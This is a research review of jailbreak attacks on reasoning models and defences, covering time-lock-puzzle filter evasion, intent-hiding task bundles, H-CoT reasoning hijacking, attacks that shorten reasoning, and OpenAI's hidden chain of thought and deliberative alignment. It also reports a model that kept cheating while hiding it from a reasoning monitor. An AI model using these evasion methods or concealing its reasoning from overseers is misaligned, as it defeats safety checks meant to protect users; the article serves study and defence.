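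In a small example, *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. An outsider starts with 2 and squares it ten times, taking the remainder after division by 77 each time, and gets 16. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and gets the same solution from 2^4 = 16. In a real puzzle, the primes are enormous and *t* can be very large, but the maker's calculation is still short.

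In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random digits. Language models use random digits to choose each word, so the attacker has a text generator write an innocent prompt using this string in place of its usual random digits. The result reads like any other prompt from that generator. A model built for the purpose can recover the digits from the text, solve the puzzle and carry out the request. A filter without time for the squarings needed to solve the puzzle cannot tell that the prompt contains anything hidden.

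The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. Quantum computers would break the 1996 version, though newer designs may resist quantum attacks. The proof also assumes that ordinary prompts vary enough to carry the hidden digits and that the filter lets ordinary prompts through.

The filter is assumed to be weaker than the model partly because providers want filters to be fast and cheap. A more principled reason is that if a trustworthy filter were as capable as the model, the provider could use it to answer questions instead of the untrusted model. An equally capable filter that wasn't trustworthy would need a filter of its own.

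The theorem covers only filters much weaker than the model. If the model can take *t* steps, the theorem applies to filters that take fewer than about *t*^ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. As an illustration, if ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to about a million. A filter that used a hundredth of the model's compute could take ten billion steps, so the theorem would not cover it. In the conference version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball and colleagues conclude that "resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability", which goes further than their proof. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that the theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, but that attackers might still find inputs that fool it.

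The proof also does not establish that any chatbot now in use is vulnerable. Ball and colleagues construct a special model that looks for hidden puzzles, which ordinary models do not do. Marinov and Fitzgerald state that the theorem does not show an arbitrary deployed model to be jailbreakable. Quanta Magazine's headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore too strong if readers take it to cover every system.

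An outside body that imposes a filter on models it cannot inspect needs the filter to work on all of them, including a malicious one. Ball and colleagues reasonably give this as their answer to the criticism that their model is contrived. They also point out that theoretical flaws can become practical, as in 2016, when thieves took more than $60 million from a project on the Ethereum blockchain through a weakness that had once looked like an unlikely special case.

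Ball and colleagues' result about output filters is stronger in one respect, because it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But it concerns answers whose harm takes more computation to detect than the filter can do. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. They concede that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a toxin seem closer to that easy case, so the theorem is more worrying for subtle harms than for the usual jailbreak.

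Ball and colleagues also tested two small filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts, and Google's ShieldGemma let through 79%. The filters then also screened answers from models that other developers had fine-tuned to answer harmful questions. With both stages screened, 20% to 23% of prompts got past Llama Guard and 66% to 71% got past ShieldGemma, though some of those answers may have been harmless. Encoding the prompts raised Llama Guard's miss rate to between 66% and 88%, depending on the encoding.

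These encodings were simple, with no time-lock puzzles, and a filter might learn to decode them with better training. The results are evidence that small filters are weak, which is a more ordinary problem than the one in the theorem. A later attack inspired by the theorem worked on several commercial chatbots, though its lead author, Jaiden Fairoze, told Quanta Magazine, "We didn't really use any actual cryptography."

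### Harmful requests in harmless company

A cheaper disguise is to ask for several things at once. Tian and Tandon (2026), in *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, analysed this method in October 2026. They give each task a probability of being harmful and assume that a filter judges a bundle of *k* tasks by the average:

*r* = (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_*k*) / *k*.

Here ε_*i* is the estimated probability that task *i* is harmful. If *r* equals the average of ε over all the tasks a user might have sent, the bundle gives the filter no new information about the user's intent. Tian and Tandon call this prior–posterior matching.

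In the paper's data, a typical harmful request scored about 0.97 and a typical harmless task about 0.006. Adding one harmless task lowers the average to 0.49, and adding three lowers it to 0.25. To reach 0.10, roughly the average if one request in ten were harmful, the attacker needed a median of almost nine harmless tasks.

Finding a small bundle that matches the average exactly is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. This gives the defender little protection because a real filter is more likely to block anything above a threshold, and an attacker can get below the threshold by adding the least suspicious tasks one at a time.

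The assumption about averages is more doubtful, because a filter could judge a bundle by its most suspicious part. Adding harmless parts would then not help the attacker. But the filter would still have to find the suspicious part, and Tian and Tandon made this harder by having a language model rewrite each bundle as a single connected request.

The tests used small open-weight models with no filter in place. Qwen3-4B answered 3% of 100 harmful requests when asked directly. With up to 20 attempts that each added one harmless task, the share rose to 86%, and with 80 further attempts using larger bundles it reached 96%. Another version of the model, the same size but with different later training, reached only 73%. If attempts were independent and all requests equally hard, 86% in 20 attempts would mean a success rate of about 9% per attempt, so a provider watching for repeated failures would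 see many of them.

Larger bundles also tended to distract the models from the harmful task. With six tasks in the bundle, Qwen3-8B's average score for carrying out the harmful one was 53% of its score for direct requests, and Mistral 7B's was 26%. These averages include refusals, so they do not show that the successful answers became worse. The experiment had no filter, so its success rates are evidence about refusal training, and the theory of how to get past a filter remains largely untested.

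### If the filter can read the reasoning

A provider that hides the chain of thought from users can still read it, which weakens several of these arguments. The proof about reversible rewriting assumes that the filter sees only the finished answer, but a reasoning model often works in plain language before it encodes anything. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) reports that recent models with reasoning switched on deciphered requests and drafted their replies in ordinary English, whereas some older models could produce only gibberish in cipher. A monitor that reads such reasoning would not have to decode the cipher itself.

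The same applies to a request behind a time-lock puzzle. Solving the puzzle takes a lot of computation, but reading the solution takes little, so a weak monitor could benefit from the stronger model's work. Ball and colleagues' theorem does not require the model to write that work down, and a malicious model could do it silently or encode its reasoning too. Long calculations are probably the hardest to do silently, because a language model does a limited amount of step-by-step work for each token it writes. Thousands of squarings in a row would be difficult without written notes or a tool.

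Mixed requests should also become easier to catch, since a model has to pick out the harmful task before answering it and may do so in its reasoning. Mosaics would still be hard to catch. The bookshop assistant doesn't know why the customer is asking, so its reasoning about which guests are left-handed would be as innocent as its answer. The bookshop would have to connect her three conversations to suspect anything.

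## September 2024 to January 2025: hidden reasoning as a defence

When OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it kept the model's reasoning readable to its own staff and monitors but hid it from users. Its stated reasons were user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the chain of thought in future. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want competitors to train their own models on the reasoning.

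OpenAI wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user, but this works only if the model writes freely. A model trained to reason in acceptable language might learn to leave its unacceptable plans out of the text. OpenAI therefore decided not to train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or to suit users' preferences. It later found some support for this concern. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI reported that a model penalised for reasoning about cheating still cheated, though less often, and that the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating.

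If the reasoning has not been trained to follow the rules, it may contain material that the answer must leave out. OpenAI did not want users to see an "unaligned chain of thought", so hiding the reasoning became part of the defence.

A provider could monitor the reasoning and still show it to users, so monitoring alone would not require hiding it. The case for hiding it depends on leaving the reasoning untrained and on a commercial motive unrelated to safety.

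OpenAI admitted that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages and tried to make up for them by training the model to repeat useful ideas from the reasoning in its answer and by showing users a summary. Both measures reveal some of the hidden content, so they have to leave out the harmful parts while keeping the useful ones.

### Warnings and objections

OpenAI also policed the secrecy. Within days, users reported emails warning them about their questions to the new model. The emails told them to "halt this activity" and threatened them with loss of access, according to PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity*. As Landymore, in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, reported, the emails accused users of "attempting to circumvent safeguards". (Strawberry was the model's code name.)

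Some users thought the phrase "reasoning trace" triggered the warnings, and others thought the word "reasoning" was enough. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, received a warning inside the chat after telling the model *not* to say anything about its reasoning trace. If his account is right, the system probably reacted to the phrase rather than to his intent. Users can easily trigger a check like that by accident, and someone who knows about it can avoid it without much trouble.

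Willison objected to the secrecy itself, because developers paid for reasoning tokens they could not read. OpenAI suggested allowing around 25,000 of these tokens for a suitable prompt. If a complicated prompt gave a bad result, developers could not see where the reasoning had gone wrong. Willison wrote that interpretability and transparency were "everything to me" and called the change a big step backwards.

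His complaint was about building software, but Landymore raised a similar concern about security. People outside OpenAI who try to break models to make them safer cannot see the reasoning either, which leaves more of the responsibility with the company. An outside tester can still find a harmful answer, but has more difficulty explaining why the model gave it or checking whether a refusal came after harmful reasoning.

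### Teaching the model the rules

In December 2024, OpenAI published *Deliberative alignment*, which describes how it trained the o1 models to refuse. The paper attributes many jailbreaks to two features of earlier models. The models had to respond without time to work through difficult requests. They also had to infer the rules from large numbers of labelled examples, because developers used the written policy to produce the labels but never trained the models on the policy itself.

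Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the policy and trains it to reason about that text before answering. The training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives a reasoning model a set of prompts along with the parts of the safety policy relevant to each one. The model writes reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
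3. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on what remains: the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. Since the policy is no longer in front of it, the model has to learn what the policy contains as well as how to apply it.
4. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model practises on more prompts, and the scoring model rewards it for good results.

To train the bookshop assistant never to give away an ending, the manager would include the written rule in its practice conversations. She would then select the best conversations, remove the rule from them, and train the assistant on what remained. When a customer later asked in Morse code how a novel ended, the assistant could translate the question, recall the rule and recognise that it applied.

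OpenAI published a real example much like this one. A user encoded a request with ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and added instructions meant to make o1 comply. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the request letter by letter and found that the user wanted a payment method the police could not trace. It identified the encoding as a trick, went through the relevant policy and refused. GPT-4 could also read encoded requests, but it often answered them. o1 probably did better because it first turned the request into plain English, the form that refusal training covers best. This makes deliberative alignment a plausible remedy for mismatched generalisation, though a single example chosen by the developer cannot show how often it works.

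In September, OpenAI had announced that it could not train policy compliance into the chain of thought, yet this method trained the model on reasoning that cited its policies. The two can be reconciled, because showing a model examples of careful reasoning is different from penalising it whenever its reasoning looks bad, and it is the penalties that would teach it to hide things. But then it matters whether the scoring model in the final step reads the reasoning or only the answer, and OpenAI did not specify which when it announced the method.

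Deliberative alignment gives the provider another reason to hide the reasoning, because an attacker who could read it would see which rule had blocked the request.

### How o1-preview compared with GPT-4o

OpenAI published safety scores for o1-preview on the day of its release, and the table shows a selection of them. The StrongREJECT score runs from 0 to 1, and the other figures are percentages. Higher is better in every row.

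| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to ordinary harmful requests | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Safe answers to jailbreaks and difficult cases | 71.4 | 93.4 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks collected from people | 77.0 | 96.0 |
| StrongREJECT, a public set of jailbreaks | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| Answers to harmless requests that look harmful | 92.4 | 97.6 |

o1-preview had hardly any room to improve on GPT-4o in handling ordinary harmful requests. It improved much more on jailbreaks, and failures on those collected from people fell from 23% to 4%. StrongREJECT is a harsh test because it counts only the most effective jailbreaks for each request. o1-preview also answered more of the harmless requests in the last row than GPT-4o did, which helps rule out the possibility that it simply refused more of everything.

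The share of safe answers rose from 48.3% to 94.9% for exploitative sexual content, but only from 84.5% to 90.0% for severe harassment.

In December, OpenAI reported that o1 also did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks while still answering harmless requests. By then, o1 scored close to the maximum on many of OpenAI's hardest safety tests. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the results but noted that people had designed these jailbreaks against models without deliberative alignment. He thought a model could detect most of the jailbreaks he had seen just by checking whether the prompt looked like one, and he expected attackers to develop new ones aimed at o1's reasoning.

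The comparison also doesn't show whether the improvement came from thinking longer or from being taught the policy, because GPT-4o and o1-preview differed in their training as well as in whether they reasoned before answering.

### Giving the same model more time

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, ran a better-controlled test at OpenAI. They asked o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini for different amounts of reasoning and measured how often attacks succeeded. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect. In most experiments, the amount of reasoning was the only part of the defence they changed.

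This idea offered hope in a field that had made little progress. Zaremba and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's recent remark that specialists in adversarial machine learning "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". Making models larger had not helped much either.

Many of the tests used arithmetic, which is harmless and makes it easy to judge whether an attack worked. The model received a maths problem and an instruction to ignore a marked passage, whose text the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model respond with 42, with the correct answer plus one, or with the correct answer times seven.

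One attack filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour, as in many-shot jailbreaking. It succeeded more often with longer passages, but at any given length, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In the original many-shot attack, an attacker could cancel out extra refusal training by adding examples. Attackers can add examples here too, but the defender can counter them by having the model reason for longer.

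Attack success did not always fall steadily as reasoning increased. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, the attack failed with very little reasoning, became more successful with a bit more, and then declined. Zaremba and colleagues think the model at first had too little time to solve the problem and then multiply the answer by seven.

Zaremba and colleagues also planted instructions in web pages that the model had to read to answer a factual question. The instructions were to output a particular word. With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. In a longer browsing task, raising the number of planted instructions from 1 to 256 made little difference. These injections were simple, and the researchers suggested trying stronger ones.

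When a version of o1 that accepts images reasoned for longer, it generally classified pictures altered to fool image recognition more accurately. It also did better on the unaltered pictures, so part of this gain came from better image recognition overall.

The strongest attack used soft tokens, which are arbitrary lists of numbers that replace words in the model's input. The researchers adjusted these numbers until the model was likely to produce a sample of its own earlier reasoning followed by the wrong answer. A customer could not do this, because it requires access to both the model's parameters and its chain of thought. More reasoning helped on nearly every task, but with enough unrestricted soft tokens the attack succeeded almost every time. *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, a follow-up, says the benefit of reasoning fades when attackers can optimise their input in this way or use images,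 but argues that reasoning can still help.

In one successful soft-token attack, the model's reasoning solved an algebra problem correctly, noted that the marked passage should be ignored, and concluded that the answer was 259, but the model then answered 42. A monitor searching the reasoning for bad intentions would have found none, although one that compared the reasoning with the answer could have caught the mismatch.

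### Harmful requests

Results for real jailbreaks are more mixed. Zaremba and colleagues first combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks. For each request, they averaged the safety scores of the worst tenth of the responses, the method used for the StrongREJECT row in the table above. This roughly simulates an attacker who knows in advance which three or four jailbreaks work best for each request. Scores rose almost steadily as the models reasoned for longer.

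The researchers then asked 40 human red-teamers to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. The red-teamers did not know which level they were attacking, and they tried to obtain erotic or extremist content, or help with illicit behaviour or self-harm. The researchers collected 20 successful prompts at each level and tried them on the other four.

| Level of reasoning | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
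|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Going from the least reasoning to the most about doubled the average number of attempts needed. If every attempt had the same chance of success, these averages would correspond to 9% per attempt at the lowest level and just over 4% at the highest. The three middle levels are hard to tell apart. Copied prompts worked less often as reasoning increased, but each percentage is based on 80 prompts, so the small differences between the top three levels may be chance. The improvement is real, but the figures don't suggest that the success rate was falling towards zero, and a skilled person could still get through in an afternoon.

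More reasoning helped least against an automated attacker that could rewrite the request. The attacker was a small reasoning model with up to 25 attempts. After each one, it received a description of the target's response and used it to plan the next. It resembled PAIR, an earlier method in which one model revises jailbreaks aimed at another, but it could choose any strategy. It usually succeeded on harmful requests within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned.

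It tended to start by trying to remove any sign of bad intent. Much of the information in these requests has both harmful and legitimate uses, so OpenAI's policy might allow the rewritten request. Zaremba and colleagues give an example from a related test, where they put the harmful requests into the past tense. When asked how people used to get away with plagiarism, the model gave a general account of copying and poor paraphrasing. The automated judge scored this as harmful help, but the researchers found nothing illegal in it. Even human judges often disagreed about such answers.

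Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and the safety policy to the law. More time helps a judge apply a clear law correctly, but it cannot settle what an unclear law means. The bookshop assistant's rule against revealing endings plainly covers a customer who asks in Morse code who the murderer is. It is less clear whether the rule allows the assistant to discuss the novel's treatment of guilt, and more time thinking about the rule would not settle that.

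"Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness" lists four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack. The model has to distinguish instructions from other text, a policy has to exist, the model has to know that policy, and it has to apply the policy to the case at hand. Longer reasoning helps with the last of these. In the arithmetic tests, the prompt took care of the other three by marking the untrusted passage and stating the rule, but real harmful requests do not come with such labels.

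OpenAI's post about the study, also called *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), gives the same explanation: some of the requests were for information that is not always forbidden, so the attacker could find a context in which the rules allowed an answer. This is convincing for plagiarism but less reassuring for explosives, another subject in the test set, because an attacker who gets help building a bomb from an innocent-looking question has succeeded whether or not the model broke a rule. Zaremba and colleagues support their explanation with examples but do not count how many of the attacker's successes were harmless. Ambiguity explains some of the flat result, but it is unclear how much. The result seems fairly solid, since Wu and colleagues later found that longer reasoning did little for refusals in open-weight models either.

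### Attacks on the reasoning process

If a model is safer when it reasons for longer, an attacker can try to make it reason less. Zaremba and colleagues call this attack "Think Less". Their human red-teamers found a prompt that shortened the reasoning, and the researchers combined it with 64 examples of the wrong behaviour. The combination worked much better than the examples alone against o1-mini, but it mostly failed against o1-preview. A different prompt might have worked on o1-preview.

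Hiding the reasoning does not prevent attacks that shorten it. Providers usually report how many reasoning tokens they charged for, so attackers can tell whether a prompt has shortened the reasoning without reading it. The provider also has this count, and Zaremba and colleagues suggest flagging requests that lead to unusually little reasoning. Most of the other attacks they tested did not shorten the reasoning, so this check would not catch them.

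Models also sometimes reasoned for far longer than usual at a given setting and appeared to get stuck in unproductive loops. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of cases than in typical ones. Zaremba and colleagues call this "nerd sniping" and suggest that an attacker could cause it on purpose by giving the model a distracting problem to use up its time. The evidence for such an attack is thinner, because long reasoning may just mean the case was difficult. However, their automated attacker sometimes found such distractions by itself.

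How the model uses its time matters, as well as how much it has. OpenAI called its approach the most naive one available because it gave the models more time without teaching them to use it well.

### Reasoning and hiding are separate defences

Discussions of o1 often merge the claim that reasoning before answering makes a model better at refusing with the claim that hiding the reasoning makes it harder to jailbreak. The experiments from this period support the first claim, with the exceptions above, but did not test the second. As Wu and colleagues point out, Zaremba and colleagues assumed throughout that attackers could not see the reasoning, so their results cannot show what difference seeing it would make.

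A proper test of whether hiding the chain of thought helps prevent jailbreaks would use one model at one level of reasoning and two groups of attackers, only one of which could read the chain of thought. If both groups needed about the same number of attempts to jailbreak the model, hiding the reasoning would do little to protect its answers. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Resistance to jailbreaks was not among the three reasons it gave in September 2024 for hiding the reasoning, and deliberative alignment would work the same way on a model that displayed it.

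Hiding does protect whatever harmful material the reasoning contains, and safety scores based only on answers take that protection for granted.

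## February to July 2025: what an attacker gains from seeing the reasoning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong open-weight reasoning model whose chat service showed users the full chain of thought. By July, several research groups had measured what attackers gain from seeing such reasoning. It can supply text for the next attack, and it can contain the harmful help itself. Nobody in this period ran the comparison described above between attackers who can read the reasoning and attackers who can't, so the evidence on how much it helps attackers to read why an attempt failed is indirect.

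### Imitating the model's own reasoning

*H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for "hijacking chain-of-thought", uses a model's displayed reasoning to build an attack. The attacker's request includes text that imitates this reasoning, and the model tends to continue from it.

Kuo and colleagues tested the attack on 50 requests covering ten topics, including terrorism, human trafficking, self-harm and cybercrime. In each request, the user poses as an instructor, such as one training police officers or therapists, and asks how criminals operate. The user wants a scheme, the steps to carry it out, a realistic example and the reasons it works. OpenAI's policy allowed general information about harmful subjects for education, so a model had to distinguish that from these requests, which went much further. They used refusal by o1 as a criterion for choosing the requests, so o1's near-perfect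 starting score is partly a result of the selection and a poor basis for ranking it against other models.

Kuo and colleagues divide a model's reasoning about such a request into two phases. In the justification phase, the model considers whether its policy allows an answer. In the execution phase, it works out the answer. Real reasoning often switches back and forth between the two.

The researchers first took the reasons o1 displayed for refusing, reversed them, and included the result in the request. o1 still refused. This is mild evidence that seeing a model's objections doesn't help an attacker much if they simply deny them, although a subtler attacker might make better use of the same information.

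They then left out the justification and imitated only the execution phase, which worked. To write the imitation, they had to see how o1 reasons when it is willing to answer, and o1 displayed this reasoning for any harmless question. The attack exploits the model's inability to reliably distinguish its own reasoning from similar text supplied by a user. Suppose a customer hands the bookshop assistant a note claiming that the manager now permits spoilers. The assistant may check the rule. If the customer instead supplies a plot summary in the assistant's own style that breaks off just before the ending, the assistant may finish it.

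The table shows the share of attempts that failed, with and without the attack. Failures include replies that engage with the user but contain no criminal methods. A language model also rated each reply for harm from 0 to 5, with failures scored as 0.

| Model | Failed, no attack | Failed, H-CoT | Harm, no attack | Harm, H-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99.2% | 5.4% | 0.04 | 4.30 |
| o1-pro | 98.8% | 2.4% | 0.04 | 4.57 |
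| o3-mini | 91.6% | 2.0% | 0.40 | 4.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.8% | 3.2% | 3.77 | 4.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 8.4% | 0.0% | 4.28 | 4.71 |

For o1, successful attacks rose from 4 in 500 attempts to 473 in 500. Kuo and colleagues' headline result, a fall in refusals from 98% to below 2%, is slightly steeper than the average fall for any of the OpenAI models.

The harm ratings suggest that H-CoT's successes were substantial, with an average rating of about 4.5. An older attack, SelfCipher, succeeded on o1 in 32% of attempts, but those successes averaged only about 1.6 (0.50 across all attempts).

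The attack made less difference for R1 and Gemini than it appears from the table. Each model refused only two of the 50 requests in all five ordinary attempts, so a user could already get harmful answers to the other 48 by trying up to five times. Kuo and colleagues mostly attacked these two models with reasoning from attempts that had already succeeded, so the attack made success repeatable on requests where it was likely anyway.

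o1 itself changed during the study. It refused fewer of the plain requests in February than in January, and its refusals also varied with the apparent location of the user. Kuo and colleagues suspect that competition from DeepSeek led OpenAI to relax its safeguards, but the timing is their only evidence for that.

Later models resisted the attack better, some much better. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran H-CoT on 100 requests from a public test set as a baseline for their own attack. H-CoT succeeded on 66% of the requests with Grok 3 mini, 65% with o4-mini, 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These requests were different from those used for the figures above, which may explain part of the drop.

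### What full concealment would have prevented

OpenAI was already hiding o1's chain of thought when Kuo and colleagues attacked the model, but ChatGPT displayed a summary that gave them enough to imitate.

In the web version of o3-mini, OpenAI had begun to replace the reasoning summary for some dangerous requests with the word "None", a change Kuo and colleagues welcomed. But their attack depended on the reasoning that o1 displayed for harmless questions, which this measure leaves visible. To keep this reasoning from attackers, OpenAI would have had to remove the summaries for ordinary work too, taking them away from users who relied on them.

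Even that would have left the weakness in place. Kuo and colleagues attacked o3-mini through an interface that displayed no reasoning, using text they had prepared from o1's summaries. They describe the result as somewhat worse than for o1 and suggest that text tailored to o3-mini would do better. But their figures show a higher success rate for o3-mini, 98.0% against 94.6%, so using o1's text doesn't seem to have weakened the attack. Text from o1 also worked on the two requests that R1 and Gemini had refused every time, so the attack can transfer from one company's models to another's.

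A provider that hides its model's reasoning completely is therefore still exposed if a similar model elsewhere displays its own, and anyone can read the reasoning of an open-weight model. Kuo and colleagues did not test whether text taken from R1 would work on o1, or whether an imitation would work if its writer had never seen a reasoning model's output. If such an imitation worked as well, seeing the reasoning would have contributed almost nothing to the attack. The transfer results don't rule this out, but I think they make it likely that full concealment would have slowed this attack rather than stopped it.

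Kuo and colleagues also suggest a defence that does not depend on secrecy. The provider would separate any reasoning-like text from the core of the user's request, judge the core alone, and discard the extra text if the core is dangerous. An attacker would presumably try to make the two hard to separate, but would no longer benefit just from sounding like the model.

### Harmful reasoning before a safe answer

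An attacker who wants harmful information may not need another attempt if the reasoning already contains it. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge R1's reasoning and answers separately. The table gives the share of each that GPT-4o judged safe.

| Test | Reasoning | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 48.5% | 51.6% |
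| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 38.9% | 49.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 18.9% | 33.2% |

R1's reasoning was less safe than its final answers in every test, and the gap was widest for jailbreaks. R1 answered 33.2% of jailbreak attempts safely. Even if all its safe reasoning led to safe answers, safe answers to at least 14.3% of attempts must have followed unsafe reasoning. This is at least 43% of the attempts that R1 appeared to resist.

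Some of this reasoning would have been useful to an attacker. When a user asked how to break into the United Nations' networks, R1 went through several methods, then noted that this was illegal and refused. In other cases, R1 identified the danger early and reasoned about a safer alternative, mentioning only general information related to the subject. Zhou and colleagues regard these latter cases as less serious, so the gap in the table overstates how much practical help the reasoning contained.

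Kuo and colleagues found that DeepSeek's chat service often displayed a harmful answer before its moderation check replaced it with an apology. Anyone who saved the text before it was replaced kept both the answer and the reasoning.

The pattern has persisted in newer models, but it is weaker than R1's results suggest. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models about 41,000 prompts each, and two language models scored the reasoning and the answers from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles. On average, the reasoning scored as more harmful than the answers for all 15 models. The developers of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the models tested, normally give outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, so the reasoning scores for those two probably describe summaries.

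The largest average gap was 0.0278 points, but an average that small can still include serious cases. It would be about the same if roughly one response in seven had a faultless answer but its reasoning got the worst possible score on a single principle.

The results for severe violations are more mixed. Li and colleagues tested three small open models on two sets of 2,000 prompts. In four of the six comparisons, more answers than pieces of reasoning contained a severe violation. In the wider study, one model's reasoning was harmless and concerned a video game, but its answer gave instructions for real weapons, so the answer needs to be checked even when the reasoning is visible.

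A provider that displays its model's reasoning has to filter that text too, and current safety classifiers are slightly worse at judging reasoning than prompts or answers. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for such classifiers, 14 of 18 scored highest on prompts, lower on answers and lowest on reasoning. One scored 88.3 on prompts, 86.1 on answers and 84.3 on reasoning, where 100 means no misses and no false alarms.

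### Longer reasoning, with and without secrecy

Zaremba and colleagues had shown that o1-preview and o1-mini resisted many attacks better when they reasoned for longer. In July 2025, Wu and colleagues tested whether this still held if attackers could read the reasoning.

The researchers controlled the length of each model's reasoning with budget forcing, which sets a fixed number of reasoning tokens. When the model reaches that number, the software ends the reasoning and prompts the model for its final answer. If the model tries to finish early, the software adds a word such as "Wait" and the model continues. The study covered 12 open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and Phi families, and budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

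The models had three tasks. In the prompt injection task, they had to carry out an instruction on a passage of text and ignore a stray question in the passage. In the prompt extraction task, they had to keep a password in their instructions secret from a user who tried to trick them into revealing it. In the last task, they had to refuse 450 harmful requests, from insults to malware. Wu and colleagues scored the answers first, then scored the reasoning separately. The table shows how often the models resisted as the budget rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

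| Task | Scoring the answers | Scoring the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B rose from about 35% to about 75% | R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% to below 20% |
| Prompt extraction | QwQ-32B rose from about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B fell by roughly 60% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B stayed at around 70% | Models fell by 20% to 40% |

The results for answers agree with those from OpenAI's models. Longer reasoning helped when the prompt stated a clear rule but made no noticeable difference for harmful requests. This may be because the requests are ambiguous, as Wu and colleagues also suggest.

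When they scored the reasoning, more computation made the models less robust on every task, which they call an inverse scaling law.

The injected instructions were harmless, so the prompt injection figures are less alarming than they look. In one example, the passage was about a corporate accounting law, the injected question was what books are made of, and the supposedly malicious content was the answer, "paper". A model that answered the injected question in its reasoning but left the answer out of its reply did what its user wanted. The high starting score is also partly due to the 100-token limit, since a model that has to stop so early may never reach the injected question.

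Budget forcing also lengthens reasoning artificially. It made these models continue past the point where they would have stopped, whereas a commercial model usually ends its reasoning on its own. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *Leaky Thoughts* and suspect that the added words lead models to reconsider conclusions they had already reached.

They found the same split between answers and reasoning in privacy tests. Their models acted as personal assistants that held a user's details and had to decide which to share when, for instance, booking a restaurant. As the reasoning budget rose from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the proportion of answers that withheld inappropriate details rose by an average of 9.85 percentage points across three models, but the proportion of reasoning that contained private details also rose, by 12.35 points. Part of the improvement in the answers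 came from a general reluctance to share, because two of the three models also became less willing to share details that the task required.

### Why longer reasoning reveals more

Wu and colleagues explain the decline with a short calculation. They treat certain tokens as forbidden, such as a secret password or words that break a policy, and assume that each new token has a probability of at least *p* of being forbidden, whatever the model has written so far.

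The first token is then acceptable with a probability of at most 1 − *p*. If it is acceptable, the same limit applies to the second, so both are acceptable with a probability of at most (1 − *p*)². For *L* tokens the limit is (1 − *p*)^*L*, which gives

P(at least one forbidden token) ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*.

If *p* is 0.0001, a 1 in 10,000 chance per token, then 100 tokens give 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%. The result rises to 9.5% with 1,000 tokens and 80% with 16,000.

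The formula is the same as for repeated jailbreak attempts, but it does not require the tokens to be independent. It does require the risk to be at least *p* at every step, which is a strong assumption. A model that has decided to refuse may spend the rest of its reasoning on how to word the refusal, with almost no risk of a forbidden token. If the one-in-10,000 risk lasted only for the first 500 tokens, the total risk would stay just under 5% however long the model continued. Without the assumption, the argument shows only that further text cannot remove a forbidden token that an attacker has already read.

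Some harmful requests probably carry a high risk of putting forbidden text into the reasoning and others almost none, with extra tokens mattering mainly for those in between. If every token carried the same risk, even a 5% chance of forbidden text in 100 tokens of reasoning would grow to more than 99.9% at 16,000. The measured decline was only 20% to 40%.

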